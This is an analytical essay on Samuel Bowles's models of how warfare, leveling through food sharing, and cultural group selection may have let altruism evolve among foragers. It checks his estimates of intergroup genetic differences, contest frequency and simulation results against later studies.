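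An altruistic gene could become even more unevenly distributed than other genes if altruists left a group together. Bowles imagines a founder who wants companions of his own type but can recognize them only a tenth of the time, and otherwise picks at random. Even if the original group is enormous, the two new groups will differ as much in their share of altruists as if each were a random sample of 100 people. If the founder recognizes types a fraction r of the time, the equivalent sample size is 1/r². But keeping non-altruists out is itself a public service, since it takes effort and benefits everyone in the group.

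Bowles also cited an FST of 0.102 for a subspecies of chimpanzee whose way of life may resemble that of early humans. *Male-Mediated Gene Flow in Patrilocal Primates* reports a much lower FST between groups of another subspecies, the western chimpanzee. It is about 0.02, which is what Wright guessed for humans.

Langergraber, Schubert and colleagues (2011) found similar levels of genetic difference between groups in chimpanzees and humans (*Genetic differentiation and the evolution of cooperation in chimpanzees and humans*). *Rapid evolution of cooperation in group-living animals* treats this as evidence against the view that humans cooperate so much because their groups are unusually distinct genetically. Chimpanzees also kill members of neighboring groups, so frequent conflict does not obviously set humans apart either.

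Bowles's 2006 model does not require human groups to be more distinct than chimpanzee groups, so the comparison is only limited evidence against it. In 2009 he wrote that some other warlike animals may be about as differentiated as humans. If group differences and conflict are similar in humans and chimpanzees, something else has to explain why humans became more altruistic, and leveling could be that factor. Status is less closely linked to reproduction in humans than in other primates, which fits this explanation. *Rapid evolution of cooperation in group-living animals* suggests another explanation. If selection favors cooperation more strongly once it is common, two species with similar groups can remain at very different levels of cooperation.

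### From raids to one contest in seven generations

Bowles's third input is k, the probability of a contest. For the 2006 paper, Bowles averaged archaeological evidence from seven sites and regions and found that violence caused about 13 percent of deaths, with a range from about 4 percent at a site in Sweden to 24 percent in Nubia. Ethnographers' records from seven hunter-gatherer peoples implied that war killed about 0.5 percent of the population each year. If a generation lasts 25 years, about 4 percent of people die each year from all causes, so war accounted for roughly one death in eight. Adding the Ache, among whom war caused a third of deaths, raised the ethnographic average to 15 percent of deaths.

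Most fighting among foragers consisted of raids and ambushes that killed a few people at a time, unlike the decisive contests in the model. To represent this fighting in the model, Bowles imagined two equal groups that fight every generation, with one winner and one loser. Five hunter-gatherer peoples had gained or lost an average of 16 percent of their territory per generation, so he let the winner's land and population grow by 15 percent and the loser's shrink by 15 percent. No forager data separate the winners' death rates from the losers', so he used wars between non-foragers and assumed that losers died in battle at four times the rate of winners. He estimated that war would then kill 5 percent of the winners and 22 percent of the losers each generation.

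The winning group would end the generation at 1.15 × 0.95, or 1.09 times its original size, and the losing group at 0.85 × 0.78, or 0.66 times, a difference of 0.43. In a decisive contest the difference is 2, because the winner has size 2 and the loser size 0. Decisive contests that happen with probability k per generation therefore have the same average effect as constant skirmishing if 2k = 0.43, so k is 0.215, or one contest every 4.7 generations.

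Bowles also made the calculation with territory alone. The difference is then 1.15 − 0.85 = 0.30 and k is 0.15, or one contest every 6.7 generations. He chose this lower estimate and rounded it to 1/7. The 2006 value of k therefore comes from changes in territory among five peoples. The death rates were not used to calculate it and are only a reason to think that it may be too low.

Bowles used population growth as indirect support. Forager populations can grow by more than 2 percent a year, enough to double in about 35 years, yet the human population hardly grew for the 100,000 years that ended 20,000 years ago. Bowles considers frequent catastrophes the most plausible explanation. Temperatures sometimes changed by as much as 8°C within two centuries, and he expects these changes drove hungry bands into one another's territory. But slow growth shows only that many people died or had few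 surviving children. It cannot show how many of the catastrophes were wars, or that groups with more altruists survived them better.

### Disputes over the war estimates

The 2009 paper has a larger sample, with 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic estimates. War causes an average of 14 percent of deaths in each set, but the estimates vary widely. The figure is 46 percent at one cemetery in Nubia, 3 percent at another nearby, and zero at a site in Niger. A few very violent sites raise the archaeological average. The archaeological median is 8 percent, because eight of the 15 estimates are 8 percent or lower, although Bowles gives it as 12 percent in his summary.

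The sites may not be typical. Many mobile foragers did not bury their dead, so cemeteries overrepresent the groups that did, and archaeologists may be more likely to publish burials that show signs of violence. Archaeologists can seldom tell from a skeleton whether the killer came from another group or the same one, so the estimate includes killings within groups, which don't contribute to competition between groups.

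Other biases make the figures too low. Fewer than a third of the arrow wounds that US Army surgeons treated during the Indian Wars reached bone, so arrows would have killed many people without marking their skeletons. Most skeletons are also badly incomplete. In one Californian collection of 2,185 people, more than 90 percent of the bones are missing. Bowles lists biases in both directions but cannot calculate how far they cancel out.

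Some researchers doubt that war was common before agriculture. In *Myths About the Evolution of War*, Glowacki describes a heated debate between those who see war as an ancient force in human evolution and those who see it as a recent development. Both sides rely on recent foragers and other animals to infer what early humans did. Bowles, whom Collins quotes in *Conflict and social evolution*, answers the skeptics by pointing to hunter-gatherer burials that contain smashed skulls, stone points lodged in bone and skeletons missing forearms that were taken as trophies. This is good evidence that foragers sometimes fought lethal wars. But most of the sites in his sample are less than 12,000 years old, so we can learn little from them about how often people fought during most of the period in which altruism is supposed to have evolved.

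### Arnhem Land and altruism without leveling

Ideally, estimates of war and of genetic differences would come from the same set of neighboring foragers. Bowles found such a set in Arnhem Land, on the northern coast of Australia, where rock paintings of battles are up to 10,000 years old. The FST among seven Aboriginal groups there is 0.040. Ethnographers' records give the share of deaths due to war for three peoples in the area, the Murngin, Tiwi and Anbara.

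Bowles used a new method to estimate how often contests occur from the share of deaths caused by war. In the model, everyone in a losing group dies, and groups lose half of their contests on average, so the share of people who die in war is k/2. If war causes a fraction δ of deaths, k is 2δ. For the Tiwi, δ is 0.10, so a decisive contest would happen once every five generations. The new method favors altruism much more than the old one. Under it, all war deaths fall on the losing side, and the winners' children replace the dead. At the average δ of 0.14, k is 0.28, about twice the value Bowles used in 2006.

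He then calculated the highest cost at which altruism could spread. He published results for λA = 2, and halving λA halves them.

| People | Deaths due to war | 26 people, λA = 2 | Very large group, λA = 2 | 26 people, λA = 1 | Very large group, λA = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 21% | 0.133 | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.035 |
| Tiwi | 10% | 0.064 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.008 |

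The columns for very large groups are safer to rely on because they leave out the doubtful terms in n. Ethnographers also observed the three peoples at different times. The Murngin figure covers 1910 to 1930, while the Anbara figure covers 1940 to 1960, when the Anbara had recently settled, so the difference between the two figures may partly reflect the period.

The 2009 model does not include leveling, so the altruist bears the full cost c. Altruism can still spread at costs of up to 0.09 with Bowles's median FST of 0.075, an average δ of 0.14, λA = 2 and very large groups. Under the main assumptions of the 2006 model, the limit in very large groups was 0.012 without sharing and 0.035 with two-thirds of payoffs pooled.

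The claim that leveling was crucial therefore depends on how strongly war selected for altruists. Pooling two-thirds of payoffs triples the maximum reproductive loss at which altruism can still spread. Bowles's changes to k and λA between 2006 and 2009 raise this limit almost eightfold, by a factor of two from k and a factor of four from λA. If the later values are right, leveling would still help altruism to spread, but altruism could spread without it at most of the losses Bowles considered in 2006. If the earlier values are right, altruism that reduces a person's offspring by more than a percent or two would need leveling to spread.

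Most of the difference comes from λA, for which Bowles had no data in either paper. He defends the value of 2 with an example in which one group has 10 percentage points more altruists than its opponent. The group with fewer altruists is then 1.5 times as likely to lose as its opponent. With λA = 1/2, it would be about 1.1 times as likely. Both values are believable for small bands with simple weapons, and researchers could not tell from cemeteries which is closer to the truth. A λA of 2 cannot hold for groups whose shares of altruists differ greatly, because the chance of survival would rise above 1, but neighboring groups with an FST of 0.04 would rarely differ by that much.

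Bowles also estimated how much being a warrior might reduce a person's expected offspring. He assumed that everyone in a defeated group dies, and that in a victorious group a fifth of the altruists die and none of the others do. If war causes 14 percent of deaths, altruists lose 2.8 percent of their expected offspring. With the median FST and very large groups, such bravery can spread without leveling if λA is above about 0.62, a value between the two that Bowles tried in 2006. Below that, it would need leveling to spread, and food sharing provides little leveling for fighters.

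## The same mechanism when cooperation is learned

In Bowles's model, people inherit altruism genetically, so it can decline within a group only as fast as altruists are outnumbered by the children of others. When people learn to cooperate from one another, cooperation can decline within a lifetime. A herder who notices that a neighbor shirks guard duty and has fatter cattle may start shirking too. Copying better-off neighbors takes the place of natural selection within groups. A custom can spread between groups through conquest, migration toward successful groups, or imitation of them.

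Leveling can slow the decline by changing whom people copy, even if it has no effect on how many children anyone raises. This removes one weakness of the genetic argument, which is that sharing food does not equalize reproduction. But sharing food helps only if people compare food when deciding whom to copy. If young men copy whoever has the most wives, equal portions of meat will make little difference.

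### Copying in proportion and copying by rank

Models of learning usually call people who help others cooperators and everyone else defectors. Suppose a large camp has equal numbers of each, and a cooperator brings home 8 baskets of food while a defector brings home 10. Once a year, everyone compares food with a random member of the camp. If that member has more, the person copies their behavior with a probability of 5 percent for each extra basket. A cooperator who meets a defector therefore has a 10 percent chance of switching. Half of the camp cooperates and half of the cooperators meet a defector, so cooperation falls by 2.5 percentage points in the first year.

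If the camp pools half its food, the gap halves to 1 basket, the chance of switching drops to 5 percent and the first year's loss to 1.25 points. In general, when people copy in proportion to payoff differences,

Δp = −p(1 − p)(1 − t)g

where p is the share of cooperators and g is the chance, without sharing, that a cooperator copies a defector he meets. This is Bowles's equation for the decline of inherited altruism with g in place of the cost c. With g at 0.10, cooperation falls from 90 to 10 percent of the camp in about 44 years. Pooling half the food extends this to 88 years, and pooling nine-tenths extends it to 440.

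If people copy by rank, anyone who meets a person with more food adopts that person's behavior with a probability of 10 percent, however small the difference. Defectors are ahead by 1 basket if the camp pools half its food and by 0.2 baskets if it pools nine-tenths. In both cases, the share of cooperators falls by 2.5 percentage points in the first year, as it would without sharing. Only complete pooling stops the decline. Lucky and unlucky hunts do not change this, because partial pooling shrinks all differences in food by the same factor without changing anyone's rank.

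Mistakes make rank copying more sensitive to sharing. Suppose people compare their food with a typical error of 2 baskets (the standard deviation of a normal distribution). A defector then looks better off than a cooperator 84 percent of the time without sharing, 69 percent with half the food pooled, and 54 percent with nine-tenths pooled. Some defectors copy cooperators by mistake, and the camp's net loss in the first year is 1.7, 1.0 and 0.2 points in these three cases. Pooling therefore reduces the loss from rank copying if it makes the remaining gap hard to see.

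Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed much of the theory of cultural group selection, used a rule closer to proportional copying in simulations with Gintis and Bowles. According to *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, a person with payoff w_i who meets someone with payoff w_j copies that person with probability w_j/(w_i + w_j). In the example, a cooperator copies a defector 56 percent of the time, and a defector copies a cooperator 44 percent of the time. Pooling half the food cuts the unrounded difference between these figures from 11 points to 5.6.

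### Conquest, borrowing and migration

In the same simulations, groups meet in pairs and one takes over the other. If the two have equal shares of cooperators, each wins half the time. A group of cooperators always defeats a group of defectors. This corresponds to a λA of 1/2 in Bowles's model.

In 1995, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used ethnographers' records from New Guinea to estimate real rates of conquest. According to Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*, they found that the share of clans going extinct per generation ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 percent across peoples, with a median of 16.7 percent. In Bowles's model, half of all contests end in extinction, so the median corresponds to a k of about 1/3, more than twice the 1/7 he assumed.

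Clans in New Guinea typically went extinct when they lost a war and most of their members fled to relatives in other clans. The refugees' genes survived, but their clan's customs could disappear if they adopted their hosts' customs. Conquest can therefore select among customs with much less killing than selection among genes requires.

Even so, it would spread a custom slowly. Suppose clans with the custom never go extinct, a sixth of the other clans do in each generation, and surviving clans fill the vacancies at random. The custom then takes about 24 generations, or 600 years, to go from 10 to 90 percent of clans. If the custom only halves the risk of extinction, this takes about 1,150 years. At the median extinction rate, a clan lasts 150 years on average, while the camp in the earlier example lost most of its cooperators in 44 years. The copying rate in that example is invented, but people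 can plausibly change their habits much faster than clans die out. So conquest this slow can spread cooperation only if strong leveling or some other force keeps people cooperating.

Boyd and Richerson (2002), in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, modeled how customs can spread faster if people imitate successful neighbors in other groups. The process suits customs that benefit the individual once enough others follow them. For example, under a rule of mutual help, each follower might get 10 baskets multiplied by the share of the camp that follows the rule, while anyone who ignores it gets 4. If the whole camp follows the rule, each person gets 10 baskets. In a camp without followers, the first person to adopt the rule would get almost nothing, so everyone stays at 4. Followers do better than those who ignore the rule only once more than 40 percent of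 the camp follows it.

Suppose members of the poor camp sometimes compare themselves with people in the rich one, again switching at 5 percent per basket. Some adopt the rule, do badly and drop it. If fewer than about 6 percent of comparisons are with the rich camp, the rule never reaches 40 percent. With more contact it passes 40 percent, and ordinary copying within the camp then completes its spread. Sharing reduces the contact needed, because early adopters fall less far behind their campmates while the rich camp looks as attractive as before. If the poor camp pools half its food, contact in about 3 percent of comparisons is enough. Past 40 percent, however, sharing slows the rule's spread, because followers are now ahead and sharing narrows their lead.

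*Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) recounts that Boyd and Richerson also modeled migration. In their model, people move to more successful groups and adopt the local behavior. The successful group grows and its customs spread, provided newcomers adopt them quickly enough.

### A threshold for competition between groups

Competition between groups must reach a certain strength before it can sustain costly cooperation. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, calculated that strength for a population of very many large groups. Their model tracks f(p), the density of groups in which a share p of members cooperate. With τ for time,

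∂f/∂τ = −∂/∂p[p(1 − p)(π_C(p) − π_D(p))f] + λf[G(p) − Ḡ]

Here π_C and π_D are the payoffs of cooperators and defectors, G(p) is the average payoff in a group, and Ḡ is the average over the whole population. The first term represents competition within groups, which moves every group toward full defection because defectors earn more. The second term makes groups with above-average payoffs more common, either because they multiply or because other groups copy their composition. λ is the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them. It is unrelated to Bowles's λ, which is the chance of surviving a contest.

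Cooperation lasts if λ is above

λ* = θ[π_D(1) − π_C(1)]/[G(1) − G(0)]

The numerator contains the extra payoff a defector gets in a group where everyone else cooperates. The denominator is how much better off a group of cooperators is than a group of defectors. θ measures how scarce highly cooperative groups are at the start. In a simple family of starting distributions, 10 percent of groups begin with more than 90 percent cooperators if θ is 1, and 1 percent do if θ is 2.

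If a cooperator gives up c so that someone else gets b, the threshold λ* is θc/(b − c), which is 1 when b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 2. Below the threshold, every group ends up with only defectors and a payoff of 0. Above it, the population's average payoff settles at G(1) − (θ/λ)[π_D(1) − π_C(1)]. With these values and λ = 2, that average is 1, compared with 2 in a population of only cooperators.

Cooney and colleagues do not analyze a redistributive tax, so the following step is an addition to their model. Let each group pool a fraction t of all payoffs and return equal shares. Someone who earned π now receives (1 − t)π + tG. The defector's advantage shrinks to (1 − t)[π_D(1) − π_C(1)], but G does not change, because the tax only moves payoffs around within the group. The threshold becomes

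λ*(t) = (1 − t)λ*

In the example, pooling half of all payoffs lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.5. At λ = 0.8, cooperation disappears without this tax but survives with it, and the average payoff is then 0.75. If people copy strictly by rank, they are just as likely to copy the defector at any t below 1, so the tax does not change the threshold.

The effect of sharing also depends on whom people share with. Cooney and colleagues consider people who put some weight on the payoff of the person they interact with, which has the same effect as pooling income with that person. At λ = 0.8 and θ = 2, cooperation without sharing requires a benefit at least 3.5 times the cost. The required ratio falls to 2.25 if the whole group pools half of all payoffs, and to about 1.8 if each pair pools half of its payoffs. Pooling in pairs lowers the ratio more because helpers get back part of the help they gave,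 while in a large group almost none of it returns to them.

The tax has limits even in this favorable setting, where groups exchange no members and only copying within groups makes them less cooperative. The threshold rises in proportion to θ, so redistribution cannot make up for a complete lack of cooperative groups at the start. In some games, a group does best with a few defectors. Cooney and colleagues show that in those games even unlimited competition between groups cannot raise the average payoff above that of an all-cooperator group, and the tax cannot do so either.

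### When conformity or punishment already protects cooperation

Conformity adds a pull toward whatever most people do. A simple way to include it is to write the change in the share of cooperators as

Δp = p(1 − p)[D(2p − 1) − (1 − t)g]

where D is the strength of conformity. With g at 0.10 and D at 0.08, cooperation declines from any starting point without sharing. If the group pools half its payoffs, conformity wins as long as more than 81 percent of members cooperate. A slow decline has become a stable custom. With D at 0.20, cooperation is stable above 75 percent even without sharing, and pooling half lowers this only to about 63 percent. Leveling therefore matters most where conformity is present but slightly too weak.

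With punishment, the effect of leveling depends on whether pooling also offsets part of the penalty. Suppose defectors in the half-cooperative camp are fined 3 baskets, leaving them with 7 while cooperators have 8. Pooling half of what remains cuts the advantage of cooperating from 1 basket to 0.5. But the camp cannot share the pain of a beating, so if a beating is as bad as losing 3 baskets, pooling half the food doubles the advantage of cooperating from 1 to 2. Sharing therefore lets a group keep people cooperating with milder punishments, as long as the group does not compensate the people it punishes.

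Punishing others can be altruistic if the punisher loses something by it. In Boyd and colleagues' simulations, cooperation increased with the strength of punishment and the frequency of conflict between groups, and decreased as punishers lost more by punishing. Cooperation was more successful when punishers lost something only on meeting defectors, since they then lose little in a group where nearly everyone cooperates. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025) describes groups of ten students playing a game in which they could contribute to a common good and punish those who did not. Later groups received advice or returning players from earlier ones, and over these "generations" the players learned to coordinate punishment.

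Punishment also uses up resources that a group could spend on competing. *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (Cooney 2024) rebuilt Boyd and colleagues' simulations as equations. When groups with higher average payoffs win contests, strengthening punishment can at first lower the population's long-run payoff, and raise it only once punishment is very strong. If punishing takes more from the punisher's own payoff, the share of punishers can even rise while everyone becomes poorer. A redistributive tax avoids this drawback as long as people keep working as hard as before.

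### How different neighboring cultures are

Cultural group selection also needs groups that differ, and migration erodes learned differences more slowly than genetic ones. In the river example, five generations of migration reduced FST from 0.36 to 0.04. If nine in ten migrants learn their behavior from their new neighbors, FST is still 0.29 after five generations.

In 2009, Bell, Richerson and McElreath compared neighboring countries using answers to the World Values Survey, and concluded that culture gives selection between groups more scope than genes do. Handley and Mathew report that another analysis of the same survey found FST values of 0.10 to 0.20 between countries. By contrast, the largest genetic FST among 27 adjacent ethnic groups in one province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo was 0.002.

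In their survey of norms among Kenyan herders, Handley and Mathew also tested whether cooperation follows these cultural boundaries. The 759 participants came from nine clans of the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. Nearly all of them judged 16 stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. Each participant heard about strangers from only one kind of group, such as another clan or another ethnic group.

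People were much less likely to endorse helping a stranger from a culturally distant group. An increase in FST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted probability. Differences in norms about raiding were the best predictor. Geographic distance had no significant independent effect, but its correlation with cultural difference was so high (0.93) that the two are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew also assigned the same average FST to everyone who judged strangers from another ethnic group, except Rendille who judged Samburu. The result may therefore partly reflect hostility between ethnic groups, regardless of how much their norms differ.

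The Rendille are an exception. They endorsed helping Samburu more often than helping members of another Rendille clan, although they were culturally closer to the other clan. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders of this small and militarily weak people deliberately cultivated good relations with a stronger neighbor. Norms can apparently change because people see a reason to change them, even without selection through competition between groups.

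Turchin objects that New Guinean clans often die out, but the larger groups they belong to, which share a language, rarely do. New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages. Selection depends on both how often groups die out and how much they differ. If peoples differ ten times as much as clans but die out a tenth as often, competition has roughly the same force at both levels. In the Kenyan data, cultural FST was at most 0.058 between clans and between territorial sections, but at least 0.087 between peoples. The extinction rate of clans should therefore not be combined with the FST of peoples.

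### Objections to cultural group selection

Some critics doubt that borrowing customs from successful neighbors is group selection. Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, asks why a custom would spread within the new group unless it benefited the individuals who adopted it. In the mutual help example, it does benefit them once 40 percent follow the rule. But differences between groups determine which custom reaches that point, and people who looked only at their own camp would never adopt the helping rule. A broader complaint is that group selection is a redundant label. Henrich, in a reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, points out that biologists still study sexual selection although it is part of natural selection.

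A more serious objection is that people may design norms for their own benefit, which would not require selection between groups. Smith argues that individuals and groups evaluate and shape their institutions, and that these institutions often help the group because its members' interests overlap, especially in conflicts with outsiders. Handley and Mathew reply that this cannot easily explain Kenyan raiding. In one Turkana area, raids cause half of all deaths among adult men. Elders periodically try to negotiate peace, and everyone could gain from it, yet prevailing norms encourage raids on other peoples while discouraging raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana. This is a good argument that norms do not simply serve everyone's interests, but it does not rule out norms that serve a few people, such as young men who want cattle.

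Evidence from other studies is mixed. In *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca*, Gomila and a coauthor report that fieldwork in two highly multi-ethnic regions did not support two central predictions of the theory. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) used models and an experiment to show that neither competition between groups nor repeated interaction reliably supports cooperation by itself. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue that modest punishment can produce much cooperation even without group selection.

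Smith's review is most damaging to the idea that conformity keeps groups culturally distinct. Experiments seldom find conformity in situations that call for cooperation. People who can observe others in economic games tend to copy high earners, and cooperation often falls because the highest earners are the most selfish. Stated norms can also be a poor guide to behavior. Mukogodo parents in Kenya say they prefer sons but invest more in daughters, so a high FST calculated from survey answers may overstate how much groups differ in behavior.

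If Smith is right, leveling matters more than it would among conformists, because sharing can weaken the tendency to copy high earners. Even moderate sharing would help if participants weigh how much more a defector earned. If they copy the top earner whatever the margin, they would keep abandoning cooperation until the gap was too small to notice.

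## Simulations in which sharing and altruism evolve together

Every calculation so far has taken the sharing rate as given. But sharing may harm a group, for example if people work less when others eat part of what they bring home. Groups that share could then lose contests to groups that do not, and the custom that protects altruists would disappear. Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz published a simulation in 2003 that tested whether sharing could spread despite this harm. In the simulation, people inherit altruism genetically and groups pass on their customs. Altruism and sharing both start at zero.

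### One generation, step by step

The simulated population has 20 groups of about 20 people. Each group has a sharing rate t and a rate of segmentation s, the fraction of interactions that members have with their own type. Segmentation could arise because similar people live near each other, or because altruists try, with some success, to avoid non-altruists. Bowles and colleagues repeat the following steps every generation:

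1. Each person interacts once with another member of the group. An altruist pays 1 unit (c) to give the partner 2 units (b), and everyone has 10 more units from other sources. In a large group that is half altruist, altruists average 10 units and non-altruists 11. The group then shares payoffs at rate t.
2. Children replace their parents, and the group stays the same size. A person's expected share of the children equals that person's share of the group's total payoff. In the half-altruist group, altruists fall to 47.6 percent without sharing, or to 48.8 percent if members pool half their payoffs.
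3. With a probability of 0.001, a child becomes an altruist or a non-altruist at random instead of taking after its parent.
4. Each person moves to another randomly chosen group with a probability of 0.2.
5. Each group enters a contest with a probability of 0.25, or once every four generations on average. Its opponent is another group chosen at random. The group with the higher total payoff wins, after a deduction of ½(s² + t²) per member for the cost of its customs.
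6. All the losers die. The winners fill both sites with copies of themselves, and the doubled group splits at random into two. Both new groups keep the winner's s and t.

In *Computational Algorithm used in "Co-evolution of Individual Behaviors and Social Institutions"* (Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz, 2002), new customs arise by chance. Each generation, a group's sharing rate, t, has a one in ten chance of moving up or down by 0.1, and so does its s. Migration mixes the groups' genes but not their customs, because newcomers follow the customs of the group they join. A new sharing rate can spread only if the group that has it wins a contest and takes over the loser's site.

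### What happened to altruism

When the program held sharing and segmentation at zero, the average frequency of altruists was 0.06. When both customs could evolve, it was 0.52.

Bowles and colleagues used regression to estimate the two slopes of the Price equation from runs of 10,000 generations. Selection against altruists within groups was 0.102 when neither sharing nor segmentation could evolve, which is consistent with non-altruists having 10 percent more children. It fell to 0.080 when only sharing could evolve, 0.063 when only segmentation could, and 0.055 when both could. The effect of altruists on their group, β_G, stayed near 0.4.

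The proportion of altruists stays constant when selection against them, divided by β_G, equals the ratio of the variance between groups to the variance within them. That ratio was about 0.13 with or without the customs. Selection divided by β_G was 0.25 without the customs, so altruists could not spread, and 0.13 with both sharing and segmentation. By the same calculation, sharing alone would have lowered it only to about 0.19, so sharing without segmentation probably could not have kept altruists at half the population under these conditions.

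Bowles and colleagues also varied one condition at a time, with ten runs of 50,000 generations for each value. Together, the two customs raised the largest group size at which altruists were in the majority from about 8 people to about 22, and the highest migration rate from 0.13 to 0.21. When groups had a 0.3 chance of a contest each generation, the customs raised the frequency of altruists from less than 0.2 to more than 0.8.

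The customs matter in the simulation, but the conditions that Bowles and colleagues consider realistic are at the edge of the range in which altruists have a majority. They chose groups of 20, just below the limit of 22, because the median size in a catalog of 235 hunter-gatherer groups is 19. Migration averaged 22 percent per generation in a survey of 13 societies, slightly above the limit of 21 percent. The migration figures are for units somewhat larger than bands, and people may have moved between bands more often.

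The simulated groups also differed from one another more than most real ones seem to. A variance ratio of 0.13 corresponds to an FST of about 0.12, compared with the median of 0.076 that Bowles later collected from field studies. At that median and a β_G of 0.43, altruists could withstand selection against them of only about 0.035, and even with both customs they faced 0.055. But altruism in the simulation reduces a person's number of offspring by about a tenth, and a smaller reduction would not require such large differences between groups.

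Altruism can also take a very long time to appear. With a mutation rate of one in 100,000, it became common in all five runs, but only after 17,000 to 26,000 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is roughly 430,000 to 650,000 years, much longer than the 90,000 years of human history that Bowles and colleagues wanted to explain. They point out that the wait depends on how long a single group takes to accumulate many altruists, so it would be much shorter in a population with more than 20 groups, which real foragers certainly had.

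### Why sharing decays after it succeeds

In a typical run, sharing and segmentation first rise by chance, and altruists then become common. In one run, both customs rose between generations 100 and 150, and altruists were very common by generation 532. The customs declined over the next fifty or so generations. Altruism usually collapses soon after such a decline and recovers only when chance raises sharing or segmentation again. The average of 0.52 therefore combines periods when altruists were common with periods when they were not.

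Sharing declines because it lowers a group's payoff in every contest, while its benefit depends on how many altruists the group has. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same proportion of altruists, and one of them pools a fifth of its payoffs. Pooling lowers that group's total payoff by 0.02 units per member. Each altruist adds 1 unit to the group's total (the 2 units it provides minus the 1 it gives up), so the sharing group needs 2 percentage points more altruists than the other to make up for the loss.

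If both groups start half altruist and nobody migrates, the sharing group gains that lead in about four generations, which is also the average time between contests. If both start at 95 percent, it takes about eleven generations, because altruists decline slowly in either group when there are few non-altruists to exploit them. By then, the group that does not share has probably won a contest or two with the help of altruists that earlier sharing protected, and has passed on its lower sharing rate.

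Bowles and colleagues also ran the simulation with no altruists. Sharing and segmentation then failed to spread, because they burdened groups and there were no altruists to protect. This is good evidence that sharing spreads in the model because it preserves altruists. The model is limited in this respect, because real groups may share food for other reasons, such as insurance against a run of bad hunts. Sharing would then remain useful even when altruists became common, and the cycle could be weaker or absent.

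### Segmentation as a substitute for sharing

In a half-altruist group without segmentation, altruists and non-altruists both meet an altruist half the time. If segmentation (s) is 0.2, altruists meet one 60 percent of the time and non-altruists 40 percent. Altruists then average 10.2 units and non-altruists 10.8, so the gap is 0.6 instead of 1. Sharing alone, at a rate of 0.2, would reduce the gap only to 0.8. Segmentation has the larger effect because it directs more of the 2-unit benefit to altruists, while sharing spreads the 1-unit cost.

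With b = 2 and c = 1, the payoff gap between non-altruists and altruists in a group with both customs is (1 − t)(1 − 2s). Raising t from 0 to 0.2 narrows this gap by 0.2 if the group has no segmentation and by 0.1 if s is 0.25. At s = 0.5 altruists do as well as non-altruists, so sharing has no gap to reduce. Bowles and colleagues capped s at 0.5 because above that altruists would do better than non-altruists and would no longer be altruists in the strict sense.

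Each custom can therefore substitute for the other, but segmentation does so with a smaller loss to group members. Halving the gap takes 0.125 units from each member with sharing alone, but only about 0.03 with segmentation alone. This difference arises because the model assumes that equal values of s and t cause equal losses, and Bowles and colleagues had no data on either loss. If segmentation caused a larger loss, for instance because the group lost the benefits of cooperation between people with different skills, groups in the model would evolve to rely more on sharing.

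Segmentation also requires people to recognize altruists, or at least something correlated with altruism, such as where they live, while sharing requires no such knowledge. This may be a reason to expect more sharing in real groups than the simulation produced. The regression implies an average sharing rate of only about 0.2 when sharing was the only custom, far below the two-thirds that Bowles later inferred from forager diets.

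### Total defeat and random splitting

Real wars rarely wipe out the losers. Bowles and colleagues used a contest every four generations to represent the long-run effect of repeated conflict in which stronger groups slowly outbreed weaker ones. This may be reasonable as an average, but total defeat also destroys the losers' customs at once. Losers who survive as refugees or subjects would have to adopt the winner's sharing rate for it to spread.

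Lehmann compared two less drastic outcomes, in which winners either replace only some of the defeated group or take some of its resources and raise more children at home for one generation. Selection for bravery is stronger when winners move into the losers' territory, even though both outcomes give a winning group the same number of extra descendants. The home group shrinks back to its usual size after a generation, which probably removes part of the gain. Wars over meat or other movable resources should therefore favor altruism less than the 2003 simulation suggests.

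The group with the higher total payoff always wins, but this rule favors altruism less than one might expect because the total also depends on group size. Each additional member adds at least 9 units and usually 10 or more, while replacing a non-altruist with an altruist adds only 1. A group of 21 non-altruists has a total of 210 units, the same as a group of 20 people of whom half are altruists. Migration and random splitting constantly change group sizes, so chance decides many contests even though the rule is not random.

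Later models make the role of chance explicit. In *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* (2016), the more cooperative group is more likely to win, and it wins for certain if its average contribution is more than 0.1 higher. In *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction*, Böttcher and Nagler (2016) have one group die at random whenever another splits, with a probability inversely proportional to its fitness. They compare this with an earlier model in which all groups are equally likely to die.

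For 20 groups of at most 20 people and no migration, Böttcher and Nagler's formula requires a benefit-to-cost ratio of at least 1.54, or 2.11 if every group is equally likely to die. The ratio of 2 in the 2003 simulation would be enough in the first case but not in the second. Cooperation can therefore evolve without certain victory, but only if groups are nearly closed. At a ratio of 2, it fails if more than about 0.85 migrants arrive for each group that splits. The formula was derived for weak selection and rare splitting, so this limit does not carry over directly to a simulation in which a fifth of all people move each generation. Böttcher and Nagler's model also does not include leveling.

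Random splitting creates some of the differences between groups that altruism depends on. If a winning group is half altruist and divides at random into two groups of 20, their shares of altruists differ by about 13 percentage points on average. Bowles and colleagues consider random splitting a conservative assumption, because relatives, and perhaps altruists, stay together when real groups divide. Altruism could therefore survive in larger groups than it does in the simulation.

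The choice of opponents may have the opposite effect. The simulation draws them at random from the whole population, but foragers mostly fight neighbors, who may have split from the same group a few generations earlier. Contests between such similar groups do little to favor altruists.

Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, find that location can also help cooperation. They arrange groups of about 100 people in a ring, and each group interacts with its two neighbors. Cooperative groups bear costs that benefit their neighbors, so cooperation is at a disadvantage between groups as well as within them. Cooperation can still persist, especially if a dying group's most successful neighbor replaces it. Choosing the most successful group in the whole population to expand helps less, because that group usually has cooperative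 neighbors and its expansion often replaces one cooperative group with another.

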